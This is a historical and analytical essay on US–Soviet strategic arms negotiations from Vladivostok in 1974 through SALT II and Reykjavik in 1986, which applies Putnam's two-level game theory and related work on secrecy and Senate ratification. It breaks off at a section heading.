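The Interim Agreement of 1972 was due to run out in October 1977. After Jackson's amendment, no president could easily replace it with another that gave Moscow higher totals. The American delegation proposed an equal ceiling in 1973, but Soviet negotiators wanted a higher total to make up for American forward-based aircraft and for British and French missiles. MIRVs were the other obstacle. The United States had been deploying them since 1970, while the Soviet Union had only recently begun testing its own and would not accept a limit that preserved the American lead. Nixon and Brezhnev failed to agree on a MIRV limit in Moscow in the summer of 1974, five weeks before Nixon resigned.

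### Closing the gap on totals

Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, narrowed the dispute on a visit to Moscow that October. Brezhnev agreed to leave the forward-based aircraft aside. He also accepted a treaty limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles for each country, provided that the new president, Gerald Ford, promised in a separate letter that the United States would not reach that number before the end of 1985. In November the United States proposed putting its lower limit in the treaty itself and ending it sooner, so that it would stop at 2,200 until the end of 1983 and could then build up to 2,400.

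When Ford and Brezhnev met at a sanatorium near Vladivostok on 23 November, their dispute over totals had therefore narrowed to a letter and a period of about two years. Brezhnev still complained that the American position had stiffened. According to the State Department record, Kissinger told him that a letter would be "extremely dangerous" in the political climate in Washington and might not bind Ford's successor, especially if Congress did not know about it. Nixon's private letter on the Titan missiles had leaked only five months earlier.

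Brezhnev then asked about unequal limits for the whole period, with a difference in both launchers and MIRVs. Kissinger said he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds, because the last 200 American weapons would not be very good if the United States had to keep old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines just to reach an equal ceiling. Ford agreed on the substance but said he could not sell an unequal agreement at home, and that trying might bring in an administration less committed to détente, the easing of relations with Moscow. Gromyko answered that Soviet leaders would face questions too, about American bases in Europe and British and French nuclear weapons. To help with those questions, Ford reluctantly offered to give up the American submarine base at Rota, Spain, after 1983.

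Later in the evening Brezhnev left the room, and when he came back he proposed limits of 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, with no letter. Either side could reach those limits at any time after 1977. Brezhnev had told Ford earlier that Soviet generals chose the targets and politicians decided whether to shoot. Dobrynin later recalled that the decision had been harder than that, and that Brezhnev had overruled his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, in an angry telephone call from Vladivostok.

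State Department historians say the Soviets dropped their demand to count American forward-based aircraft as one of their concessions at Vladivostok, but Brezhnev said he had settled that with Kissinger in October. At the summit he gave up the 200-launcher advantage. The two sides were by then so close that diplomats might eventually have reached agreement. However, if Dobrynin was right about Grechko, that first required overruling the Soviet defence ministry, which only Brezhnev could do.

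In return, Ford dropped the American demand for a limit of 180 on Soviet heavy missiles with MIRVs, but wanted freedom to arm American bombers as the United States chose in exchange. Brezhnev objected that nobody could count an aircraft with ten missiles as one weapon. They broke off at 12:35 a.m.

### What counted as a missile

The next morning Ford offered to count "any ballistic missile" on a bomber against the limit of 2,400 if the missile's range was over 700 kilometres. Brezhnev repeated the offer, including the word "ballistic", but when he made his own proposal a few minutes later, he spoke only of "missiles". He proposed that a bomber would count once if its missiles had a range of up to 600 kilometres. If their range was longer, each missile would count separately. He also wanted to ban any with a range over 3,000 kilometres.

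Ford, still talking about ballistic missiles, said he could accept the ban if Moscow put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. After a break of almost an hour, both the ban and the limit of 200 had been dropped. Brezhnev summed up the agreement, again without using the word "ballistic", and Ford asked only whether missiles with a range over 3,000 kilometres were now allowed. The State Department record shows that Kissinger promised to put the terms in writing "exactly as the General Secretary has summed it up".

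The United States was developing a cruise missile for its bombers with a range of about 3,000 kilometres. Unlike a ballistic missile, which follows an arc like a shell, a cruise missile flies under power like a small pilotless aircraft. The Soviet draft of the aide-mémoire, which arrived on 29 November, counted all "air-to-surface missiles" with a range over 600 kilometres. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that this would cover cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, and that he must challenge it. Lodal estimated that a bomber could carry ten to twenty cruise missiles. At twenty each, 120 bombers would have used up the entire American allowance.

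Kissinger gave Dobrynin the final version on 10 December, having initialled every page. The final text was clearer on two of Lodal's lesser points, which concerned the parts of the Interim Agreement that would carry over into the new treaty. But the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* still has "air-to-surface missiles". Historians have found no substantive record of the 10 December meeting, so it is not known whether Kissinger raised the point and lost or chose not to pursue it.

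Ford seems to have believed that he had limited only ballistic missiles. On 26 November, before the Soviet draft arrived, he described the limit to congressional leaders in those terms. In January 1975, Kissinger called this "the US understanding" and predicted that Moscow would cite the aide-mémoire against it (*Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1975). The American reading fits what Ford offered, but the Soviet reading fits Brezhnev's summary and the text that Kissinger initialled. It also fits Brezhnev's stated reason for the limit, that bombers could fire long-range missiles from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences, since this applies equally to cruise and ballistic missiles.

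Ford and Kissinger had no weapons specialist with them that morning who might have asked Brezhnev what he meant by "missiles". But Lodal caught the problem while the text was still a draft, so the lack of experts at the summit cannot explain why the wording survived.

The aide-mémoire also counted "heavy bombers" without defining them. The Soviet Backfire was a new bomber meant mainly for targets in Europe, Asia and at sea, but the Pentagon believed it could reach the United States. Washington decided to classify it as heavy, though it expected Moscow to refuse. In February 1975 Sonnenfeldt and Hyland, in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)*, advised Kissinger to hold firm "if only to preserve some bargaining leverage". They doubted that the United States could count every Backfire without also counting some of its own forward-based aircraft. The Backfire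 dispute thus threatened to reopen the question of forward-based weapons, which Brezhnev had agreed to drop. Moscow had just proposed separate negotiations on those weapons, a move that Sonnenfeldt and Hyland called a breach of faith.

### The critics and the primaries

Ford and Brezhnev did not publish the figures they had agreed on. Two days after the summit, Ford gave them to congressional leaders but asked them to keep the numbers off the record because he had "just an oral agreement". Senator Strom Thurmond told him that Jackson had already said on the radio that the ceiling should have been 1,700. According to the State Department, Ford replied that Moscow had wanted the higher figure and that 2,400 was the best he could get. He added that this was well below what the Soviet Union had planned to build.

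Arms controllers also thought the ceilings too high, though Jackson was more worried about the large Soviet missiles that the agreement left alone. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) commented that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated". This was largely true of the United States. Sonnenfeldt and Hyland noted that if the Trident submarine programme fell behind schedule, the country might never have more than 1,286 missiles with MIRVs, which was below the limit. The agreement capped the competition, but neither government had to give up much to stay under the ceilings.

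Ford and Brezhnev met again at Helsinki in the summer of 1975 and made no real progress on SALT. The Defense Department wanted no limit on the number of air-launched cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 or 3,000 kilometres, according to the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 7/25/1975* (1975), while Moscow still wanted to count any with a range over 600. By autumn American officials had a possible compromise, set out in an Office of the Historian document. Each side could equip up to 300 heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles. A separate limit of 275 would cover the Soviet Backfire and, on the American side, the FB-111 medium bomber and some ship- and submarine-launched cruise missiles.

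Kissinger took a version of this to Moscow in January 1976. Brezhnev was willing to count each bomber carrying cruise missiles once under the MIRV ceiling, instead of counting every missile. Kissinger thought a separate arrangement for the Backfire was within reach. But while he was there, the National Security Council met in Washington, where the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs would not support the terms, and Ford did not overrule them.

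In February Ford proposed signing what the two sides had agreed and leaving the Backfire and most cruise missiles for later, but Brezhnev refused. An American draft for such an arrangement, the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, helps explain why. It narrowed the limit on "air-to-surface missiles" to "air-to-surface ballistic missiles". Moscow would therefore have been accepting the American reading of Vladivostok by signing, although Washington described the arrangement as postponing the dispute.

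Ronald Reagan was by then running against Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking détente. In March Ford announced that he would stop using the word, and three weeks later he lost the North Carolina primary. The Pentagon had been resisting limits on air-launched cruise missiles since at least the previous July, four months before Reagan announced his candidacy, so the primaries alone do not explain the loss of the January compromise. But the campaign made it riskier for Ford to overrule his own defence officials, because they could have confirmed Reagan's charge that he was giving too much away.

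### Vance in Moscow, March 1977

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977. Like many critics of Vladivostok, he wanted real cuts. Jackson sent him a long memorandum urging a tougher approach. On 17 March Carter told the United Nations that he wanted deep reductions, and at the end of the month his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a proposal for them to Moscow.

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Vance proposal, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
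|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,250 from 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Modern heavy ICBMs | no new silos | 150 | no new launchers |

The cuts would have fallen more heavily on the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up half of its roughly 300 modern heavy missiles, while the United States had none to give up. The limit of 550 ICBMs with MIRVs equaled the number the United States already had, and Moscow planned many more. Vance also brought a fallback offer to sign the Vladivostok numbers and leave the Backfire and cruise missiles for later talks. Brezhnev rejected both offers within days. Vance told reporters so before leaving Moscow, and Gromyko held a rare press conference to denounce the American proposal as an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage.

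Carter's openness probably made the refusal harsher, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Brezhnev had refused something very like the fallback when Ford offered it privately a year earlier. Brezhnev was also angry about Carter's public support for Soviet dissidents. More fundamentally, he had spent political capital on the Vladivostok figures and regarded them as settled, while Carter had not negotiated them and saw no reason to be bound by them. Carter broke no legal obligation, since Ford had signed a communiqué and a joint statement without numbers, not a treaty.

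Within two months, the negotiators returned to something much closer to Vladivostok. The total they agreed was only about 6 per cent below Ford and Brezhnev's, but it would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle some 250 launchers or bombers. The treaty resolved the cruise missile dispute along the lines Brezhnev had accepted in January 1976. Each bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted once, and these bombers and MIRVed missiles together could not exceed 1,320. The Backfire stayed outside the treaty, and Brezhnev gave a separate assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. The Pentagon's refusal in 1976 had thus delayed a treaty by three years without removing the main terms it disliked.

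### Before and after Afghanistan

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan at the end of December. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

The treaty was in trouble long before the invasion. In March 1977, two weeks before Vance went to Moscow, 40 senators, six more than were needed to block a treaty, voted against confirming Carter's chief SALT negotiator, Paul Warnke, whom they considered too soft. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of the 1930s before Carter had signed it. Opponents objected most to the heavy missiles, which the Soviet Union could keep and the United States could not match. The revolution in Iran had also deprived the CIA of listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests, which weakened the case that Washington could verify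 the limits. In late summer, the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba held up the hearings, although the troops had probably been there for years.

In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by only 9 votes to 6. On 20 December, a few days before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, ten members of the Armed Services Committee voted for a report that found the treaty, as it stood, contrary to American security interests. The other seven abstained.

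These votes do not prove that the Senate would have rejected the treaty. The majority leader, Robert Byrd, supported it, and some undecided senators, including Sam Nunn, were asking mainly for more military spending, which Carter had promised in December. A vote early in 1980 would probably have been close, and Carter might well have lost it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan removed whatever chance he had of winning, but it also gave him grounds to ask for a delay. The delay spared the treaty a formal defeat and made it easier for both governments to keep observing its limits.

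The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT II limits, with disputes over compliance, until November 1986. That month the United States deliberately exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by equipping one more B-52 with cruise missiles.

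## Leaders' deals and domestic ratification

The SALT compromise of January 1976 failed in Washington, not Moscow, and the Senate never voted on the treaty that Carter signed three years later. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) offered a theory of why leaders who can agree with each other may still fail at home. He described each leader as negotiating at two tables, one with the foreign leader and the other with the legislators, departments and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. A sensible concession to the foreign leader can be politically ruinous at the domestic table.

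Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 per cent of national product, Japan to aim for 7 per cent growth, and Carter to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept nearly all of these commitments. Putnam found that in each capital a faction already wanted what the other governments were demanding, but was too weak to win alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed". A leader can therefore use a summit to defeat his own ministries as well as to bargain with other leaders.

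### The two levels

In Putnam's model, negotiators reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and the people each of them represents then decide at Level II whether to accept it. Those people can only say yes or no, because both sides must approve the same text and any amendment reopens the talks. A side's win-set is the set of agreements its Level II would accept, and a deal can therefore survive only if the two win-sets overlap. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out, with or without a formal vote, so a ministry that refuses to cooperate has in effect failed to ratify.

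He also distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks a promise because it benefits from cheating, and involuntarily when its leader meant to keep the promise but could not get it approved. Inspections may deter voluntary defection, but they do not help a leader who lacks the votes for ratification. Other governments can find it hard to tell the two apart, since a leader who has changed his mind can always blame his legislature.

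### A missile ceiling

Suppose the United States and a rival are negotiating a ceiling on the rival's missiles, and the United States wants a lower ceiling than the rival does.

| Who must accept | Acceptable ceiling |
|---|---|
| US president | 60 or lower |
| US Senate | 40 or lower |
| Rival leader | 30 or higher |
| Rival military | 50 or higher |

The leaders can agree on any ceiling from 30 to 60, but the Senate rejects anything above 40 and the military rejects anything below 50, so no ceiling is acceptable to both. If the leaders split the difference at 45, they will both be satisfied, but the Senate and the military will both reject the deal.

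If the president offers senators something outside the treaty, such as a new bomber, and the Senate becomes willing to accept a ceiling of 55, then any number from 50 to 55 satisfies all four. Putnam calls such an offer a side payment. Its value depends on how many votes it changes, so an expensive programme is wasted on senators who would have voted for the treaty anyway.

The example also illustrates the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 point that a negotiator who plainly cannot concede may get better terms. If the Senate would accept 60, the rival could hold out for 60. If the Senate's limit is 55 or 52, he can get no more than that. But if the limit is below 50, there is no treaty.

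American negotiators have often argued that domestic politics limits what they can concede. In the 1970s they warned Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Kissinger made the same kind of argument in Moscow in 1972, as did Ford at Vladivostok, perhaps with more success. For this to work, the other side has to believe both that the constraint is real and that the deal on offer will pass. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Byrd to help persuade Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that doing it by 1981 was possible.

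*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, applied the theory in eleven case studies. Four concerned security, including East–West bargaining over Germany, and the rest covered economic disputes and relations between richer and poorer countries. Evans concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately, and that the tactic usually failed when they tried it. Eleven varied cases cannot establish how often a tactic succeeds, but they are a reason not to overstate Schelling's point.

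### What enlarges or shrinks a win-set

Ratification depends a great deal on what people expect to happen without an agreement. Those who would lose little if a deal failed can demand more. This is why Kissinger's office defended the 1972 freeze by estimating how many submarines Moscow would build without it.

Divisions at home can help or hurt a negotiator. Suppose that 45 per cent of a legislature would accept treaty A but prefer no treaty to B, another 45 per cent would accept B but not A, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. Both treaties could then win 55 per cent. If 90 per cent insisted on A, only A could pass, so a more united legislature would give the negotiator less choice. Arms control negotiators seldom benefit from such divisions, because few senators object that a treaty removes too many of the enemy's missiles. Senators differ mainly over how much they would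 risk to get better terms, so nearly all the pressure is to demand more from the other side.

A treaty covering several kinds of weapon also faces departmental vetoes like the one that blocked the biological weapons proposal in 1968. Putnam argues that if each department sets the negotiating position on its own subject, the combined package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad.

A two-thirds requirement for ratification almost always leaves a smaller win-set (the range of deals that could be ratified) than a simple majority would, and weak party discipline shrinks it further. A popular leader can enlarge it, because supporters may accept a deal they dislike out of loyalty. A leader can also offer more side payments than a diplomat can. For both reasons, foreign negotiators prefer to deal with heads of government, and each leader at a summit benefits if the other is popular at home.

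The same strengths weaken a leader's bargaining position, since he cannot easily claim that he lacks the power to concede. Putnam remarks that a country might get better terms if its chief negotiator were "a mere clerk". Sending a leader thus makes agreement more likely but may worsen its terms. A leader may also refuse a deal that his country would approve. In 1919 most of the Senate would probably have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with reservations that Britain and France could live with, but Woodrow Wilson would not consent to them.

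### Secret talks and the missing ratifiers

In the missile example, secrecy could help the president reach a ceiling of 52. If the talks were public from the start, senators might promise their voters never to accept more than 40, and offering them a bomber programme would then not persuade them to accept 55. Publicity also tends to draw in people who see little harm in the talks failing. By keeping the talks private, the president can settle the terms and prepare the side payment before opponents organise.

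But he can aim for 52 only if he knows where the Senate and the rival military stand. An envoy who meets only the rival leader may learn that the leader would accept 30, but not that his generals insist on 50. Even without a back channel, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. The president may also misjudge his own side if he does not consult it. Senators who first hear of the treaty when it is finished may resent that enough to lower their limit to 35, and he would then need a larger side payment than if he had consulted them.

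Most research on secrecy covers the bargaining rather than what happens afterwards. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to examine whether public scrutiny of international talks might do harm. He built on *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a model in which two agents bargain for principals who are unsure of the agents' skill. If the principals can watch, the less skilled agents bargain more aggressively to protect their reputations. They have less reason to do so behind closed doors, where the principals see only the outcome. Katagiri and Min warn of a similar problem with talks that begin between leaders, which are harder to keep private and so encourage leaders to posture.

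Opening formal meetings to the public may just move the bargaining elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines negotiations in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, including the use of informal breaks. It argues that as official sessions become public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive subjects to less visible settings.

Secrecy can also make it easier to give way. In the usual models of a crisis, leaders must make threats publicly so that backing down would hurt them at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, added a domestic audience for the leader who receives the threat. A private threat may be less credible, but the recipient can yield without his own public seeing it. Kennedy's secret assurance about the Jupiter missiles fits this account. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 US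 citizens, found public threats only slightly more effective than private ones. But its subjects judged imaginary crises, and neither paper concerns treaties that a legislature must later approve.

Negotiators may make gains that harm people outside the talks. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows after disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that governments can use private settlements to strike deals that disadvantage other countries. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled visits between leaders, which can strengthen an incumbent against a challenger at home. If the bargaining is hidden, the incumbent may grant a concession in return for the visit. In their model, the foreign power always gains from this exchange.

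The case for privacy is therefore strongest while negotiators are exploring terms and weakens as the text nears completion, when they most need to know what the ratifiers will accept.

### Why some presidents pay more

A president's reputation also affects how much he or she must concede to get a treaty ratified. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain this in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) with a model of a president, a senator who specialises in defence, and the senator whose vote decides the matter. Only the president and the specialist know whether the rival will keep the treaty, so the deciding senator has to judge by what the other two do.

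A hawkish president would agree to arms cuts only if the rival could be trusted, so his signature alone is reassuring. A dovish president might want the same cuts even if the rival were going to cheat. If the senator whose vote decides ratification always took a dovish president's word, that president could get an unsafe treaty approved. The senator must therefore sometimes reject a dovish president's treaties, including good ones.

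The dovish president can propose smaller cuts or seek an endorsement from a specialist more hawkish than the deciding senator. The specialist can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. The endorsement is still informative because, in the model, a specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Other senators can therefore judge the treaty's safety from the size of the concessions, but only if they can see them, so a secret promise would win the specialist's vote without reassuring anyone else.

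A test of the argument compared two pairs of agreements, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. The first pair was SALT I and SALT II. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber in return for their support for SALT I, though Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. But Carter had to promise more defence spending than he wanted in order to win Senator Nunn's support for SALT II.

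The other pair is a closer match. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and created no new inspection system. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. President Obama's New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 and included inspections. It counted each bomber as one warhead, so by some counts the real cuts were smaller than under Bush's treaty, yet it faced months of opposition. Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator, argued that a president who believed in abolishing nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator, which is very nearly the problem in the model.

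### The price of New START

Obama promised $80 billion for modernising American nuclear weapons and their infrastructure when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. Republicans largely let Jon Kyl, their deputy leader in the Senate, negotiate the terms of their support. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. After Republican gains in that November's elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years, but Kyl still withdrew his support.

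The administration kept its spending promises and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker. Former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also publicly supported the treaty. In December it passed with six votes to spare. Two earlier nuclear treaties, both signed by Republican presidents, had passed much more easily.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Votes above the two-thirds minimum |
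|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | Reagan | 93–5 | 27 |
| START I, 1991 | George H. W. Bush | 93–6 | 27 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | 6 |

Of the Republican senators who voted, about nine in ten supported the INF Treaty and START I, but only about a third supported New START. Obama's reputation as a dove may explain the difference, but so may the Senate's increased partisanship and Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that in their model a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves the same way as one who distrusts the treaty. The comparison with the Moscow Treaty controls for the terms better than the table does, but it involves only two treaties in different political conditions.

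Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary, though he said the $85 billion went beyond what he would have preferred. The price of winning votes was therefore only the amount above what he would have spent without the treaty, which nobody can measure exactly.

Side payments in weapons can also alarm the other country. If the president in the missile example wins over the Senate with a new bomber, the rival military may raise its minimum from 50 to 56, which would close the range again. Kreps and colleagues leave out this reaction by holding the foreign government's terms fixed. They note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised.

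### Who ratifies in a one-party state?

A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to have more reason to do so as partisanship grows. Such a commitment still needs domestic support. Departments must carry it out, Congress may have to pay for it or change a law, and a later president can drop it, as happened with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

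It is much harder to say whose approval a leader needs when no legislature can defeat him. Putnam allows for unelected ratifiers, and gives the example of the Japanese military, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. But if an analyst waits for a deal to fail and then names whoever objected as the ratifier, the claim cannot be tested. It is better to ask beforehand who controls the weapons and who could remove the leader, though even that may mislead. Marshal Grechko ran the Soviet armed forces and sat on the Politburo, so his consent would have seemed necessary, but Brezhnev apparently overruled him at Vladivostok.

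If the rival leader in the example can overrule his generals, their minimum of 50 does not matter, and any ceiling from 30 to 40 would satisfy both him and the Senate. A president who wrongly believed the generals could block a deal would pay for a bomber he did not need and accept at least ten more missiles than necessary. If he wrongly assumed that the leader could overrule them, he might sign at 40 and find the military refusing to comply. The rival leader cannot easily settle the question by describing the opposition he faces because, as Putnam points out, diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less believable than those from a democracy when they plead domestic opposition, even if it is real.

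## The Reykjavik summit of 1986

In March 1985 American and Soviet negotiators opened new talks in Geneva, with separate groups for strategic weapons, intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and defence and space. INF were land-based missiles that could cross much of Europe but not the Atlantic. The Soviet Union had several hundred mobile SS-20s, and from late 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe in response. The group on defence and space argued about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. Soviet leaders feared that a country behind such a shield might strike first, and they would not make deep cuts in their strategic missiles without limits on SDI.

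Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva that November. In their joint statement, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan had already used in speeches. The line did not oblige either government to give up any weapons, but the five official nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The two leaders also endorsed a 50 per cent cut in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and the idea of an interim INF agreement. They did not specify which weapons the 50 per cent covered, and the delegations were still arguing about that a year later.

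### Why Gorbachev wanted a quick meeting

On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that they had not come "an inch closer" to reducing arms, and proposed a short meeting in Iceland or London. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) summarises the letter and both sides' preparations. Reagan accepted on condition that Moscow release Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist accused of spying, and a group of dissidents.

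Early Soviet drafts for the meeting led with nuclear testing and space weapons, according to the Hoover Institution, but Gorbachev and his aide Chernyaev put strategic weapons first. Gorbachev warned his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. On 4 October he asked for a position with "breakthrough potential", and four days later he told the Politburo that he might make concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on British and French nuclear weapons.

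American officials expected much less. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan to treat Reykjavik as preparation for a later summit in the United States. A National Security Council paper predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" and that Reagan would have to draw him out. The best outcome envisaged in Shultz's briefing book was a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

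### Gorbachev's package

On the morning of Saturday 11 October, Gorbachev told Reagan that the Geneva negotiators had considered 50 or 100 variants and were virtually at an impasse. According to the State Department record, he then offered to halve strategic weapons without counting American forward-based aircraft or intermediate-range missiles. Both countries would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and he would stop asking for British and French missiles to be counted. The SS-20s in Asia could wait for later talks. In return, he wanted both governments to promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine research and testing on space weapons to laboratories. He also wanted negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban.

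Reagan called this encouraging but would not accept the limits on SDI. He offered to share the technology with Moscow once it worked. That afternoon Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union milk factories. Reagan also objected to leaving the SS-20s in Asia, because Moscow could move them west.

Gorbachev handed over a sheet of figures and proposed that each country halve its land-based missiles, its submarine missiles and its bombers. Reagan said he did not know all the numbers, but that the Soviet Union had more weapons and would still have more after halving them. According to the State Department record, Gorbachev answered that this was not a matter for experts, who would serve up the same "porridge" as before. But he agreed that a group of experts should meet that evening.

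### The overnight group

Paul Nitze, a veteran of SALT, led the American experts. The Americans were surprised to find Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, across the table. Edward Rowny, a retired general on Nitze's team, recalled that when the Geneva negotiator Viktor Karpov tried to intervene, Akhromeyev ignored him.

The negotiators began at eight and made no progress for hours. The Soviet minutes, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986, Record of Conversations* (1986), show Akhromeyev pressing for a 50 per cent cut in every category and Nitze repeating Washington's September position. Nitze wanted equal ceilings, with further limits within them on particular kinds of missile. Akhromeyev objected to the further limits because the Soviet Union did not plan to build many bombers and wanted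 to use its allowance for missiles. Karpov pointed out that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers, so a ceiling of 1,600 would cut far less than half.

According to participants' later accounts, Akhromeyev left at about two in the morning to consult Gorbachev and came back an hour later ready to accept equal ceilings. The experts then agreed that each side could have about 1,600 ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, and no more than 6,000 warheads. They left the limits within those totals to the Geneva negotiations.

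They also settled how bombers would count toward the limit of 6,000 warheads. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 249* (1986), which gave the American delegation its instructions after the summit, sets out the rule. Each long-range cruise missile on a bomber would count as one warhead. A bomber carrying only gravity bombs and short-range missiles would count as one warhead, however many it carried. A hundred bombers with a dozen bombs each would carry 1,200 weapons but count as only 100 toward the limit. The rule favoured the United States, which had far more bombers, but it also fitted Reagan's argument that a slow aircraft facing air defences is less dangerous than a missile that arrives in minutes.

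The experts did not resolve the disputes over SS-20s in Asia or SDI. On SDI, they argued about what the ABM Treaty already prohibited. Akhromeyev cited Article V, which bans the development and testing of space-based systems. Nitze answered that a statement attached to the treaty left room for systems based on new technology. Max Kampelman, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, said that Washington would not accept limits on work it considered legal.

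### Sunday morning

Reagan and Gorbachev discussed the Asian missiles on Sunday morning. The American experts believed that Moscow would keep 500 to 600 warheads in Asia. Reagan proposed that the Soviet Union keep 100 in Europe and 100 in Asia, and that the United States keep an equal number. Gorbachev preferred zero in Europe, and after some argument he accepted a limit of 100 warheads in Soviet Asia, with the United States allowed to keep 100 on its own territory. Reagan agreed at once, according to the State Department. A few hours earlier, Akhromeyev had not had the authority to make this concession.

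The rest of the morning went badly. Gorbachev insisted that his proposals were a package, so there could be no cuts without the ten-year pledge on the ABM Treaty. Reagan said there should be no such link. Gorbachev began to wind up the meeting, and Reagan asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing. According to the State Department record, Gorbachev replied that they were. He then suggested that Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, see what they could work out over lunch.

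### The word "laboratory"

Shultz gave Shevardnadze a new American proposal to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years. Reagan had raised that goal in a July letter, but without a deadline. Gorbachev made a counterproposal. Reagan took an hour's break to consult his advisers and returned with a final text.

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
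| Work on defences | Space components tested only in laboratories | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| By 1991 | Half of strategic arms eliminated | Half of strategic arms eliminated |
| By 1996 | All strategic arms eliminated | All offensive ballistic missiles eliminated |
| Afterwards | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

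Gorbachev asked why the American text covered strategic arms in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the second. Abolishing only ballistic missiles would have taken away most of the Soviet strategic force and left the Americans their bombers and cruise missiles. Reagan said he had received a message upstairs that the Soviets mainly cared about ballistic missiles. He added that it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. "We can do that," Gorbachev said, according to the State Department, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested leaving the drafting to the negotiators in Geneva.

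Gorbachev then returned to the word "laboratory" and said he would sign if the Americans accepted it. Reagan replied that research eventually has to go outdoors, and that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He asked Gorbachev to yield as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a point of principle. Both also cited politics at home. Reagan said that his right-wing critics were "kicking his brains out", and Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool.

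Gorbachev's limit was less firm than he made it sound. In his last appeal, he said he would sign "in two minutes" if they could agree to ban research in space. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at test sites on the ground. This new position still prohibited testing in space, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they conclude that he had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. But the change does suggest that the two sides could have explored a middle position at Reykjavik, where neither leader asked the other exactly which experiments he needed to permit or prevent.

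### The reaction in Washington and among the allies

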